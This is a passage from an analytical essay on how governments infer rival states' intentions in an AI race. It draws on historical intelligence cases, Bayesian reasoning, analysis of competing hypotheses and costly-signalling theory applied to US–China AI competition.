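In the British case, Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the borders of Eastern Europe. He relied on Hitler's writings and speeches, Germany's past conduct and the militarisation of German society. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and came away thinking him "a man who could be relied upon" to keep his word. He gave up that belief only when Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia the following March. The Chiefs of Staff, who were counting divisions and aircraft, estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military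 attaché in Berlin, also judging by readiness, predicted war in the autumn of 1939.

Carter's advisers disagreed about the same Soviet acts. In February 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant and did not mention Soviet military capabilities. Brzezinski soon saw Soviet involvement in Ethiopia as part of a larger design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was taking opportunities as they came. Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, six months after he had met Leonid Brezhnev in Vienna and felt that they understood each other. He took the invasion as a personal betrayal and said that nothing else in his time in office had changed his opinion of Soviet goals so dramatically. Vance still thought the motive was mainly defensive. In the third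 case, Yarhi-Milo said in an interview with Debenedetti (2016), *Q&A*, that Reagan "essentially ignored" intelligence reports that Mikhail Gorbachev's friendliness was a ploy.

In both Cold War cases, American intelligence agencies inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet weapons. In the 1970s, the agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also thought Soviet aims were more aggressive. Yarhi-Milo concludes that the selective attention thesis fits all three cases best. The behaviour thesis explains some of the leaders' judgements, and the capabilities thesis explains the agencies' judgements but hardly any of the leaders'.

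Three cases, all of Western democracies judging dictatorships, are weak evidence for a general law, and no comparable archive is open in Beijing. The British evidence on agencies is also weaker than it looks, because the Foreign Office, not the Chiefs of Staff, was responsible for political intelligence. Yarhi-Milo deliberately did not ask who was right, but her cases do not favour either the leaders' methods or the agencies'. Chamberlain's personal impressions misled him badly, while the American agencies did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan changed his.

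If the pattern holds for AI, an American president might come home from a summit sure of Xi's good faith while the intelligence agencies, looking at chip shipments, grow more alarmed. Neither judgment would disprove the other. The president and the agencies could at least agree before the summit on what evidence would change their minds. This matters more with AI because so much of the evidence is ambiguous, and Jervis proposed that the more ambiguous the data, the more an observer's theory shapes how he interprets them.

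Yarhi-Milo found that the agencies' reliance on weapons was also sometimes circular. They assumed something about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles had gone wrong in a similar way. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American analysts had a fair idea of what Soviet industry could produce but did not know what Khrushchev had ordered. Many assumed he would build missiles about as fast as he could, because they thought his government was bent on dominating the United States and would want them. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that America was falling behind.

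| Date | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Estimate of December 1957 | Up to 500 in the early 1960s, if Moscow gave them top priority |
| Estimate of June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place; the Air Force said 120, the Army and Navy only a few |
| Estimate of September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number in 1961 | About 4 |

Photographs from the new Corona spy satellites did most to bring down the US estimate of Soviet ICBMs. The United States was in fact ahead, with dozens of ICBMs by then. The first Soviet ICBM took hours to fuel and needed an enormous launch pad, so Khrushchev had decided to deploy very few and wait for a better design. In the meantime he aimed hundreds of shorter-range missiles at Europe and boasted about ICBMs he did not have.

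In June 1961 the agencies disagreed even though they all had much the same evidence. The Air Force, which wanted more American missiles, made the highest estimate, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made the lowest. The lowest was right, but the Army and Navy's interest in the budget was a poor reason to believe it. Analysts may have drawn too simple a lesson from this, because in the mid-1960s they repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build. The Soviet force overtook the American one around 1970.

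### Team B

Critics of those low estimates were able to challenge them in 1976, when George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, let panels of outsiders study the same secret data as the agencies and write competing estimates. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet strategic aims, which became known as Team B.

Pipes and his colleagues accused the agencies of counting hardware and then assuming that Soviet leaders wanted what American leaders would want, a stable balance in which neither side dared attack. This complaint about mirror-imaging was fair. Team B held that Moscow instead wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Soviet military writing supported part of that, and war plans that came to light after the Cold War show that Warsaw Pact officers prepared to use nuclear weapons. But, as with China's planning over Taiwan,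 these preparations did not show that the Soviet government meant to start a war.

Team B then misjudged Soviet hardware as badly as its opponents had. It expected 500 of the new Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the Soviet Union had about 235. It also looked for a Soviet system that could find American submarines without using sound. It found no sign of one, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed it already. Finding no sign is almost certain if no such system exists and less likely if one does, so the likelihood ratio for a secret system is below 1, and the result should have made Team B less worried.

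The exercise was also one-sided, because the organisers chose panel members who were already more pessimistic about Soviet aims than the agencies were, and nobody set up a team to argue that the agencies were too pessimistic.

### Indicators for AI

Analysts who study AI face a similar temptation, because chips and buildings are easier to count than plans. The table gives seven indicators they might use, with an innocent explanation for each.

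| Indicator | What it can reveal | How a state can hide it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a government could put into AI | Buying through front companies, renting computing abroad | A cloud service, or a stockpile against export controls |
| Data centres | Where a very large training run could take place | Building underground, splitting a run between sites | Ordinary online services |
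| Power | Whether a site is working, and roughly how hard | Generating electricity on site, sharing a factory's supply | Heavy demand from customers |
| Procurement | Which ministries and army units are buying AI, and for what | Classifying the tenders, buying through a civilian firm | Routine modernisation, such as software for supply depots |
| Staff movements | Where the best researchers are gathering | Leaving them in their official posts while they work elsewhere | Better pay, or a fashionable new company |
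| Secrecy | That someone now thinks the work valuable or dangerous | Continuing to publish minor results | Trade secrets, or fear of foreign spies |
| Safety testing | Whether a government fears its own systems and what risks it accepts | Testing a weaker model in public and the strongest in private | Too few qualified testers, or models too weak to need them |

Chips, data centres and power are mostly evidence of capability. As with the H200 chips, how the state uses them is better evidence of intent. Training one very large model ties up tens of thousands of linked chips for weeks, while serving customers usually produces a load that rises and falls with the working day. An operator who knew about satellite monitoring could make the two harder to tell apart by running pointless calculations at night.

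In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the silence must mean they were working on a bomb, and he was right. The same inference about AI today would raise many false alarms, because American companies began withholding details of their best models years ago, largely for commercial reasons. A change in an organisation's own habits is more informative than secrecy alone. If a Chinese laboratory that had always released its models openly stopped doing so and its senior researchers disappeared from public view, an analyst would have good reason to investigate.

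Safety testing is the hardest of the seven indicators to interpret. A government that checks whether a model can break into power grids may be trying to prevent such attacks or testing a weapon. The tests look much the same, so it matters more who receives the results and what they do next. If officials delay a model because it failed a safety test, that is good evidence of caution.

### Can anyone observe progress in algorithms?

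All seven indicators could miss a better algorithm. Jason Ross Arnold makes this point in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which is about MAIM, a plan in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. For this to work, each rival has to detect the other's bid early.

Arnold thinks that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much as chips, computing power and data centres. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. He expects progress to come in bursts, from many laboratories at once, and possibly faster than spies can report it. Each side would also have reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, and spying that could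 reveal a rival's advances could also be used to steal them.

Washington might see China stockpiling chips and prepare an attack, even though Beijing was only setting up a nationwide cloud service. It might also notice nothing unusual while a Chinese laboratory used a new design to pull ahead.

His evidence from DeepSeek is weaker than his argument. The company had published a detailed paper on the model underlying R1 in December 2024, and the cost that made headlines covered only the final training run, not the earlier research. Observers were therefore surprised at least partly because they had not been paying attention. Bick and Potter also cite R1, but they conclude that intelligence agencies should map firms, investors and researchers, whose movements can reveal progress that agencies focused on governments would miss.

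Algorithms also depend on hardware. A laboratory usually has to run many experiments to find a better algorithm, and the same algorithm generally does more on more chips. Counting chips therefore still gives a rough idea of what a rival can do, although the estimate may be wrong by a wide margin. Arnold himself accepts that agencies should keep tracking hardware. He also notes that Chinese firms' open models offer some transparency, and that lax security at American laboratories makes China's task easier.

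His objection weakens estimates of capability more than estimates of intent. A government could hide how close it was to superintelligence by keeping an algorithm secret. To hide that it wanted superintelligence, it would also have to hide the orders, the money and the people involved, and keep officials from talking.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American agencies took Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as a sign that it was building a nuclear weapon. The tubes also suited ordinary artillery rockets, and Iraq had bought them for that purpose. Richards Heuer, a veteran of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), designed *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH) to stop analysts from counting evidence in favour of their preferred explanation when it fits others equally well.

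*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) sets out the method's eight steps in detail. An analyst might use it to assess why a rival state has bought a huge number of AI chips.

1. She lists every plausible, mutually exclusive explanation. Here there are three: a secret crash programme to build superintelligence, a national cloud service, and a stockpile against sanctions.
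2. She lists the relevant evidence, including anything she would expect to see but has not seen.
3. She draws a matrix and rates each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.

| Evidence | Credibility | Crash programme | Cloud service | Stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state orders a huge number of chips | High | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A dozen leading researchers stop publishing | Medium | Consistent | Inconsistent | Not applicable |
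| A new site draws a great deal of electricity | High | Consistent | Consistent | Highly inconsistent |
| A state firm advertises computing time at the site | Medium | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| *Inconsistency score* | | *1* | *1* | *3.8* |

4. She removes evidence that does not help to choose between the explanations, such as the chip order, and considers whether she has left out any explanation.
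5. She adds up the inconsistencies. "Inconsistent" counts 1 and "highly inconsistent" counts 2, with an extra 0.4 or 0.8 if the evidence is highly credible and a deduction if its credibility is low. The explanation with the lowest score is the most likely.
6. She checks how far the result depends on a few items. If the advertisement is a cover story, the crash programme's score falls to 0 and it comes out ahead.
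7. She reports how likely each explanation is, and why she rejected the others.
8. She names future events that would change her mind. She might ask someone to try to rent computing time at the site, or check whether the missing researchers turn up at a commercial laboratory.

The matrix rules out the stockpile but doesn't favour either of the other two explanations. It also leaves out how common each one is, and states set up cloud services much more often than secret crash programmes.

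Controlled tests do not support Heuer's claim, in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, that his method of that name (ACH) is a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Dhami and colleagues studied 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom had just had half a day's training in ACH. Each had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% or 45%) and how common 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the Conda tribe a 46% chance, the highest of the four, although the Dengo tribe was the largest.

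Nine of the 25 trained analysts correctly chose the Conda, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. Only 3 of the trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained, and 20 of the trained gave at least two tribes the same rank. The training had some good effects. Fifteen trained analysts checked how sensitive their answers were to their assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst, and more of the trained analysts considered which evidence distinguished the tribes. But only one trained analyst applied the scoring rule consistently, and 9 of the 25 reached conclusions that did not match their own matrix.

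*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities the same analysts gave. Those trained in ACH gave probabilities that were less coherent (less consistent with one another) and marginally less accurate. The two papers are based on one experiment, so they should count as one test. Earlier studies were smaller, and their results were mixed. In one with 24 participants, which Dhami and colleagues review, ACH reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) in novices but not in experienced analysts. Whitesmith reported in 2019 that ACH did not reduce that bias in her test either.

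The British analysts were mostly beginners, and few followed every step, so the experiment tested ACH as people use it after brief training. Dhami and colleagues think ACH should have worked better on this tidy task than on real intelligence. That is probably true of ACH's scoring, but the task could not test the method's most plausible benefit, because the analysts did not have to think of the explanations themselves. Over Iraq, the agencies' trouble began with an explanation they had not taken seriously. On this evidence, an analyst would do well to use the matrix to check that she has considered every explanation and to leave a record for others to review, but not to calculate which explanation is most likely.

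### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule can produce a probability that takes account of how common each explanation is. Suppose the analyst combines the innocent explanations and asks only whether the rival is running a secret crash programme. She thinks about one state in ten in its position would be doing so, which gives prior odds of 1:9. She then estimates how probable each of three pieces of evidence would be with and without a crash programme.

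| Evidence | Probability if there is a crash programme | Probability if there is not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers stop publishing | 40% | 10% | 4 | 4:9 |
| The state orders a huge number of chips | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6:9 |
| A state firm advertises computing time | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 3:9 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives 3, so the odds of a crash programme rise from 1:9 to 3:9. Her estimate of its probability rises from 10% to 25%, but it is still the less likely explanation.

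The answer depends heavily on numbers she had to guess. If the ratio for the silent researchers is 2 instead of 4, the probability is 14%, and if it is 8, the probability is 40%. A colleague who started at even odds would end at 75% on the same evidence. Vance and Brzezinski may have differed in a similar way. If two analysts write their numbers down, they can at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or about what they believed before they saw it.

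The ratios can be multiplied like this only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both when a crash programme exists and when it doesn't. Suppose the analyst then learns that the same researchers have cancelled their conference talks and that their names have been removed from their university's website. Taken alone, each fact might also have a ratio of 4. If she multiplies by both ratios, the odds become 48:9 and the probability rises from 25% to 84%.

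But one decision, such as an employer's new secrecy rule, could have caused all three. Once she knows that the researchers have stopped publishing, she should expect the cancelled talks and missing names whether or not there is a crash programme. If each of those two signs is then 95% likely with a crash programme and 90% likely without one, its likelihood ratio is only about 1.06. The correct probability of a crash programme is about 27%, which is 57 points lower than the estimate she reached by counting one fact three times.

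In real cases, a shared source can be harder to spot. Before the Iraq war, American claims that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted making up the story. Five newspaper reports of a secret Chinese AI laboratory might all come from one leak, and two allied intelligence services might unknowingly be paying the same informant. Before multiplying in a new item, the analyst should find out where it came from and ask how likely she would be to see it given the evidence she already has.

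## Reading costly signals

A rival sometimes produces evidence of its intent on purpose, for example by announcing a limit on military AI or inviting foreign visitors into a laboratory. Because it does this to change someone's mind, the analyst has to judge what a government with worse aims would have done in its place.

### Why words are cheap and what a cost adds

If a promise never to use AI to dominate other states were enough to calm them, an aggressive government would make it as readily as a restrained one that meant it. Game theorists say that the two types *pool* when they act alike. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the observer learns nothing about which type it faces. The types *separate* when they act differently, so that the act reveals the type. Most real acts fall between these cases, because either type might perform them but one is more likely to.

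Cheap talk usually leads to pooling, in which states with different intentions send the same message. Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) quotes Donald Trump promising to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" and Xi Jinping demanding "complete self-reliance". A US president could say the first whether he wanted only export earnings or wanted to subdue China, and a Chinese leader could say the second whether he feared sanctions or was preparing for war. The private warnings Trager describes are an exception only because they put the rest of a relationship at risk, so they are not really cheap talk.

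A costly signal is credible if its cost deters senders who don't mean it. Yoder (2026) stresses in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that the signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything. A large expense therefore doesn't prove sincerity by itself. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that employers could use degrees to identify able workers even if students learned nothing useful, provided that weaker students found the degrees harder to get.

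### When a worried state attacks

State B is watching state A approach an AI lead large enough to dominate it. B would lose 20 units from war now and 100 from being dominated. If *p* is the chance that A is aggressive, B's average loss from waiting is 100*p*, so B does better to attack once *p* is above 20%. The threshold is the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated.

B initially estimates a 30% chance that A is aggressive, which is high enough for B to attack. A then opens its military AI laboratories to foreign visitors, which 90% of restrained states and 45% of aggressive ones would do. Out of 1,000 states like A, 700 are restrained, and 630 of them open their laboratories. Of the 300 aggressive states, 135 do the same. B's estimate therefore falls to 135 out of 765, or about 18%, and B does not attack. If 90% of both types opened their laboratories, the estimate would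 stay at 30% (270 out of 900), and B would attack.

To lower B's estimate that a state is aggressive from 30% to its threshold, a restrained state has to be about 1.7 times as likely to send the signal as an aggressive one. B also learns when a state doesn't send it. Seventy restrained and 165 aggressive states keep their laboratories closed, so B's estimate for a closed state rises to 70%, and B goes to war with the 70 restrained states as well.

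This signal helps A much more than it helps B. B would lose 20 if it attacked every time, and it loses only slightly less, 18.2 on average, if it attacks only closed states, because 135 of the 1,000 states still fool it. Aggressive states also gain from the signal.

The threshold rises with the cost of war. If B expected nuclear retaliation and put that cost at 60, it would tolerate up to a 60% chance of aggression. Doubt about whether A will gain a decisive lead also raises the threshold. In the earlier invented example of Patell and Guest's three-part fear, a rival saw a 20% chance that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States was on course for one. With that chance of a lead, B's expected loss would be only 20 even if A were certain to be aggressive, no more than its original cost of war. But if the chance of a lead rose above two-thirds while B's belief in A's aggression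 stayed at 30%, B would prefer to attack, although it had learned nothing new about A's aims.

### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make a signal costly. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a promise so publicly that voters would punish its leaders for dropping it. It *sinks costs* when it spends something now that it cannot recover, whatever it does next. Quek (2020) pointed out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later conduct, so two other combinations are possible.

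| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Payment depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| Pays now | Sunk costs, such as the price of building a foreign base | Reducible costs, such as bomb shelters, which repay some of their price if war comes |
| Pays later | Installment costs, such as the yearly upkeep of the base | Tied hands, such as a public promise |

Most real signals mix several of these. Quek reports that equipping allied airbases to store American nuclear weapons cost $384 million in total, and he estimates that keeping the weapons at a single base costs about $260 million a year. An observer should discount the future upkeep somewhat, because Washington might stop paying.

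Reducible costs can be persuasive even when they do nothing to help win a battle. Moving civilians out of danger reduces a leader's losses if war comes, but the effort is wasted if he is bluffing. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantanamo base. Soviet military intelligence later reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev received the report just before he wrote to Kennedy proposing a settlement. The same batch of intelligence included reports that American forces had gone on high alert and that an attack was close, so we cannot tell how much the hospital order mattered.

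### Quek's experiments

Quek tested all four types on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z did not withdraw from a disputed territory. He randomly assigned each person one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the version with reducible costs, X had already paid the cost and would recover it in full if it carried out its threat. Participants rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

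| Type of cost | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Threats backed by high sunk costs or firmly tied hands were more believable than a costless threat, but those backed by low costs were not. Quek thinks this fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal suggests weakness, since a determined state would have sent a stronger one. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both low and high levels. The result for installment costs is weak, because the difference between a high cost and none could easily be due to chance.

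Quek concludes that reducible costs have a strong effect, but his table gives a reason for caution. At a cost of 0, all four messages mean that X has nothing to lose, yet their average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone made more difference than a high sunk cost did. Ratings for reducible costs rose so steeply partly because they started lowest, and at the highest cost they were barely above those for tied hands.

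These people also judged a threat between unnamed countries, and none judged a promise of restraint. In Quek's earlier games, which were played for money, determined senders were more likely to sink costs, but receivers gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid. Senders may therefore overestimate how much others infer from their sacrifices.

### Can a restrained state buy trust?

Patell and Guest adapted Fearon's approach to model reassurance over AI as a two-player game. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and state B fears it. At the start, A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B knows only the odds. A chooses how large a signal to send, and B sees it and decides whether to attack. If B attacks, the game ends. If B waits, A gets its advantage and decides whether to dominate B.

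Patell and Guest solve the game with letters in place of numbers. Suppose that war costs each side 20, being dominated costs B 100, and an aggressive A gains 50 by dominating. Before the cost of any signal, the payoffs are:

| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| A gains the advantage and leaves B alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gains the advantage and dominates B | 0 | 50 | −100 |

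*Sunk costs* cannot separate the two types here. A restrained A will pay up to 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive A will pay up to 70, because it avoids the same loss and can then gain 50 by dominating B. So the aggressive state will copy any payment the restrained state is willing to make. A payment of 40 ought to alarm B, since only an aggressive state could gain by making it.

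*Installment costs* come later but fail for the same reason. A bears them whether or not it dominates B, so they do not change which choice A prefers once it has the advantage.

*Tying hands* can work by making aggression unprofitable, even if it reveals nothing about A's type. Suppose that an aggressive A, once it has its advantage, would gain 50 by dominating B but lose a stake for breaking its promise to leave B alone. With a stake of 30, it would still come out 20 ahead, so it would break the promise. With a stake of 60, it would end up 10 behind, so it would keep the promise. B could then safely wait, even though both types made the promise and B still thinks there is a 30% chance that A is aggressive. The stake has to be at least as large as the gain from domination, and a smaller one does not protect B at all.

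A stake that large is hard to find. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States profited. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing later deals, but a state that had outgrown those governments might not care.

With *reducible costs*, A stakes something tangible instead of its reputation. A could house a large stock of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if A attacked B. As with a promise, the stake would have to be worth at least what A would gain from domination.

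Tying hands does separate the types in one case. An aggressive A might prefer fighting at once to holding an advantage it could not use while B caught up. It would then refuse a stake of 70 or more. The refusal would reveal its type, but B would respond by attacking, so the result would still be war.

The argument about sunk costs assumes that the same signal costs both types the same amount. In Spence's model, by contrast, education costs less able students more. Opening A's laboratories to visitors might cost A 10 if it is restrained, because they would find little, and 80 if it is aggressive, because they would wreck its plans. A restrained A would accept the loss of 10 to avoid a war that costs 20. An aggressive A would end up 30 behind even if it opened its laboratories and went on to dominate B, so it would rather face the war. The analyst should therefore ask how much more the same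 gesture would have cost an aggressive state, not how much the rival spent.

Soviet concessions at the end of the Cold War came close to an ideal costly signal. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year later he announced that he would cut his forces by 500,000 men and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have lost the means to do it, while one that only wanted to save money would have lost much less.

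### The power shift problem

Gorbachev also had an advantage in offering reassurance, because his country was growing weaker. Reassurance is harder when the state offering it is about to become much stronger, a difficulty that Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*.

A weak state's present conduct is poor evidence of its intentions, because it may behave well to avoid punishment by stronger states. Yoder notes that in the early 2000s China had shown no significant desire to overturn the international order, but some American observers pointed out that even a hostile China would have cooperated then, to avoid containment and keep growing. The United States remained uncertain and hedged, trading with China while preparing for rivalry.

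Economic growth could also weaken a stake that a state would forfeit for breaking its promise. A trillion dollars is about 3% of what the American economy now produces in a year. If powerful AI multiplied output tenfold, the same trillion would be 0.3%, and the state would have less reason to keep its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the stake could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical objects. But a state strong enough to dominate its rival might also be strong enough to take the stake back.

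American debate about rising powers is usually about China, but in AI the United States is ahead and could extend its lead. A Chinese analyst therefore has the same reason to discount American good behaviour as American analysts had to discount China's twenty years ago. She also has to allow for a change of aims, since a government that makes a promise sincerely today may be out of office by the time the United States gains a larger advantage.

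### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

Fearon built his theory to explain threats, and Yoder gives three reasons why it fails when reversed and applied to promises of restraint.

Growing power makes a state's threats more believable and its reassurances less so. A rising state that is willing to fight over an island today will be more willing when it is stronger, while one that leaves the island alone today may only be waiting until then.

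Honest states also give up less by making threats than by offering reassurance. A government that will fight for Berlin loses nothing by saying so publicly, because it never expects to face the consequences of backing down. An honest government that disarms to reassure one rival becomes more vulnerable to others. If Washington gave up some military AI to calm Beijing, it would also have less to use against Moscow. Yoder expects this vulnerability to discourage sincere states from offering much, which makes it easier for insincere ones to pass as sincere by offering just as little.

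Public opinion also makes reassurance harder, because people tend to punish leaders more readily for weakness than for breaking promises to an enemy. In the experiments Yoder reviews, voters' disapproval added less credibility to assurances than to threats, or none at all. But Takei (2025), which Patell and Guest cite, concluded from a survey experiment that such disapproval can make assurances credible. The question is open, and few people would rely on this effect when their country's survival is at stake.

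Yoder's last reason is that a state making threats wants its rival to know which issue it cares about most, so that it gets concessions there, whereas a state offering reassurance has reason to blur its motives. During the 1960s the United States let it be understood that it would not fight for Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more convincing. Germany blurred its motives in the 1930s by explaining its expansion as the reunion of ethnic Germans. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect a wish for natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national pride, and Washington would worry far more about some of these than others. Similarly, heavy Chinese spending on AI for surveillance could be meant for control at home, which threatens the United States very little, or for espionage abroad.

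Yoder thinks reassurance is possible. One way to achieve it is for the worried state to keep up limited opposition whatever its rival does. A hostile rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly acts are more credible. American chip controls might have this effect if Beijing believed that no concession would lift them, but they would also leave a restrained China with less reason to make concessions.

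### AI policies as signals

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023). The table lists the paper's examples alongside later proposals and events.

| Type | CSET's examples | From 2025 and 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models | A proposal to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow | Voters may not punish a breach |
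| Sunk costs | Licensing rules, testing facilities | American sales of H200 chips to China, since buyers keep chips already delivered | The sales earn money |
| Installment costs | Continuing verification, accounting for chips in data centres | A proposal for steady research on making models obey such rules | Developers want obedient models anyway |
| Reducible costs | More interpretable models, work on AI standards | A proposal to keep American chips in foreign hands | The stake may be too small |

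CSET describes a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. That fits two of its four types, tied hands and reducible costs, but in the other two the sender bears the cost whether or not it backs down. CSET's examples mostly show that a developer is careful. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals would need reliable, well-tested AI at least as much as a peaceful one would, so testing facilities and interpretable models are weak evidence of restraint.

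CSET also looked at companies, including Anthropic, which gave up potential sales by holding back its Claude model until another firm had released something comparable. That was fair evidence that Anthropic did not want to start a rush. Beijing could infer much less from it about Washington, because Washington had not made the decision.

The H200 sales look like more promising evidence of US intent than any of the gestures that governments describe as responsible. A state bent on dominating China would lose more by selling it powerful chips than one that wanted revenue, so the sales are some evidence that Washington is not bent on dominance. But Washington can stop the sales whenever it likes, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with a large lead.

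Some Chinese conduct can also be read as a costly signal. A Chinese laboratory cannot take back a model once it has published it for anyone to download, and publication would hurt a state that wanted a secret lead more than one that wanted wide use. But firms choose to publish, partly to win customers, so their releases are less clear evidence of Beijing's intent. Beijing's own main gesture, its July 2025 proposal for a world organisation on AI cooperation, is a weaker signal. Yoder treats a state's contributions to the international order its rival prefers as a sign of goodwill, but this organisation would be Beijing's own project, and a China that wanted to change the existing order might propose it too.

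The American government's military conduct suggests the opposite. Its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, could serve as a public commitment to human control. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks a commander's options, and American forces already use such software. According to Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, the Pentagon has also set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects" to put AI into combat and intelligence work within months, with monthly reports to its leaders. Both sources criticise the policy, but a Chinese analyst could check these points against official documents.

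The use of AI in combat is harder to interpret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude, through a targeting and intelligence platform called Maven, in the war with Iran and in Operation Absolute Resolve, the raid that captured Venezuela's president. These operations show that Washington will use AI in war and will use force against a hostile government. They are much weaker evidence of how it would treat China, which can strike American cities with nuclear weapons. But a Chinese analyst who feared an American decisive advantage might reply that such an advantage would take away China's ability to do so.

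### How observers' beliefs affect what they see

Theories of signalling usually assume that a costly act means the same to everyone who sees it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested this on the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In two survey experiments on members of the American public, the people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs, and Iran's concessions widened the differences of opinion they should have narrowed.

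Two observers who see the same signal can end up further apart if they disagree about how much more likely it is to come from a restrained state than an aggressive one. Suppose a dove puts the chance that a rival is aggressive at 20% and a hawk puts it at 50%. If both think the signal is twice as likely to come from a restrained state, Bayes' rule moves the dove to 11% and the hawk to 33%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22. But if the dove thinks the signal is three times as likely to come from a restrained state and the hawk thinks it is only 1.1 times as likely, they end at 8% and 48%, which is 40 points apart.

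Kertzer and colleagues call this motivated scepticism: people hold evidence they do not want to believe to a higher standard. Some of the hawk's doubt could be sound, however, because anyone who thinks that aggressive states are patient and good at pretending should expect them to copy most concessions, as they do in Patell and Guest's game. The experiments used ordinary citizens, and officials with better information may behave differently. Still, officials divided in a similar way over Gorbachev. Reagan had come to trust him by 1988, yet in January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new president's national security adviser, said publicly that the Cold War was not over and suspected a peace offensive meant to divide the West.

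People also seem to weigh hostile acts more heavily than friendly ones. In the survey experiment in *Quick on the Draw*, Americans saw the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese and American officials react in the same way, one new military AI project could undo the effect of several concessions.

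An analyst can limit this bias in herself by writing down, before a rival acts, how likely she thinks a restrained state and an aggressive one would each be to make a given gesture. If she expected an aggressive China to refuse inspections of its military laboratories 80% of the time, she will find it awkward to call the inspections meaningless if Beijing accepts them. She can also ask her most suspicious colleague for the same estimates. If no concession would change that colleague's mind, it is useful to know that before designing a policy meant to reassure people like him.

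## Judging whether a rival's goals will last

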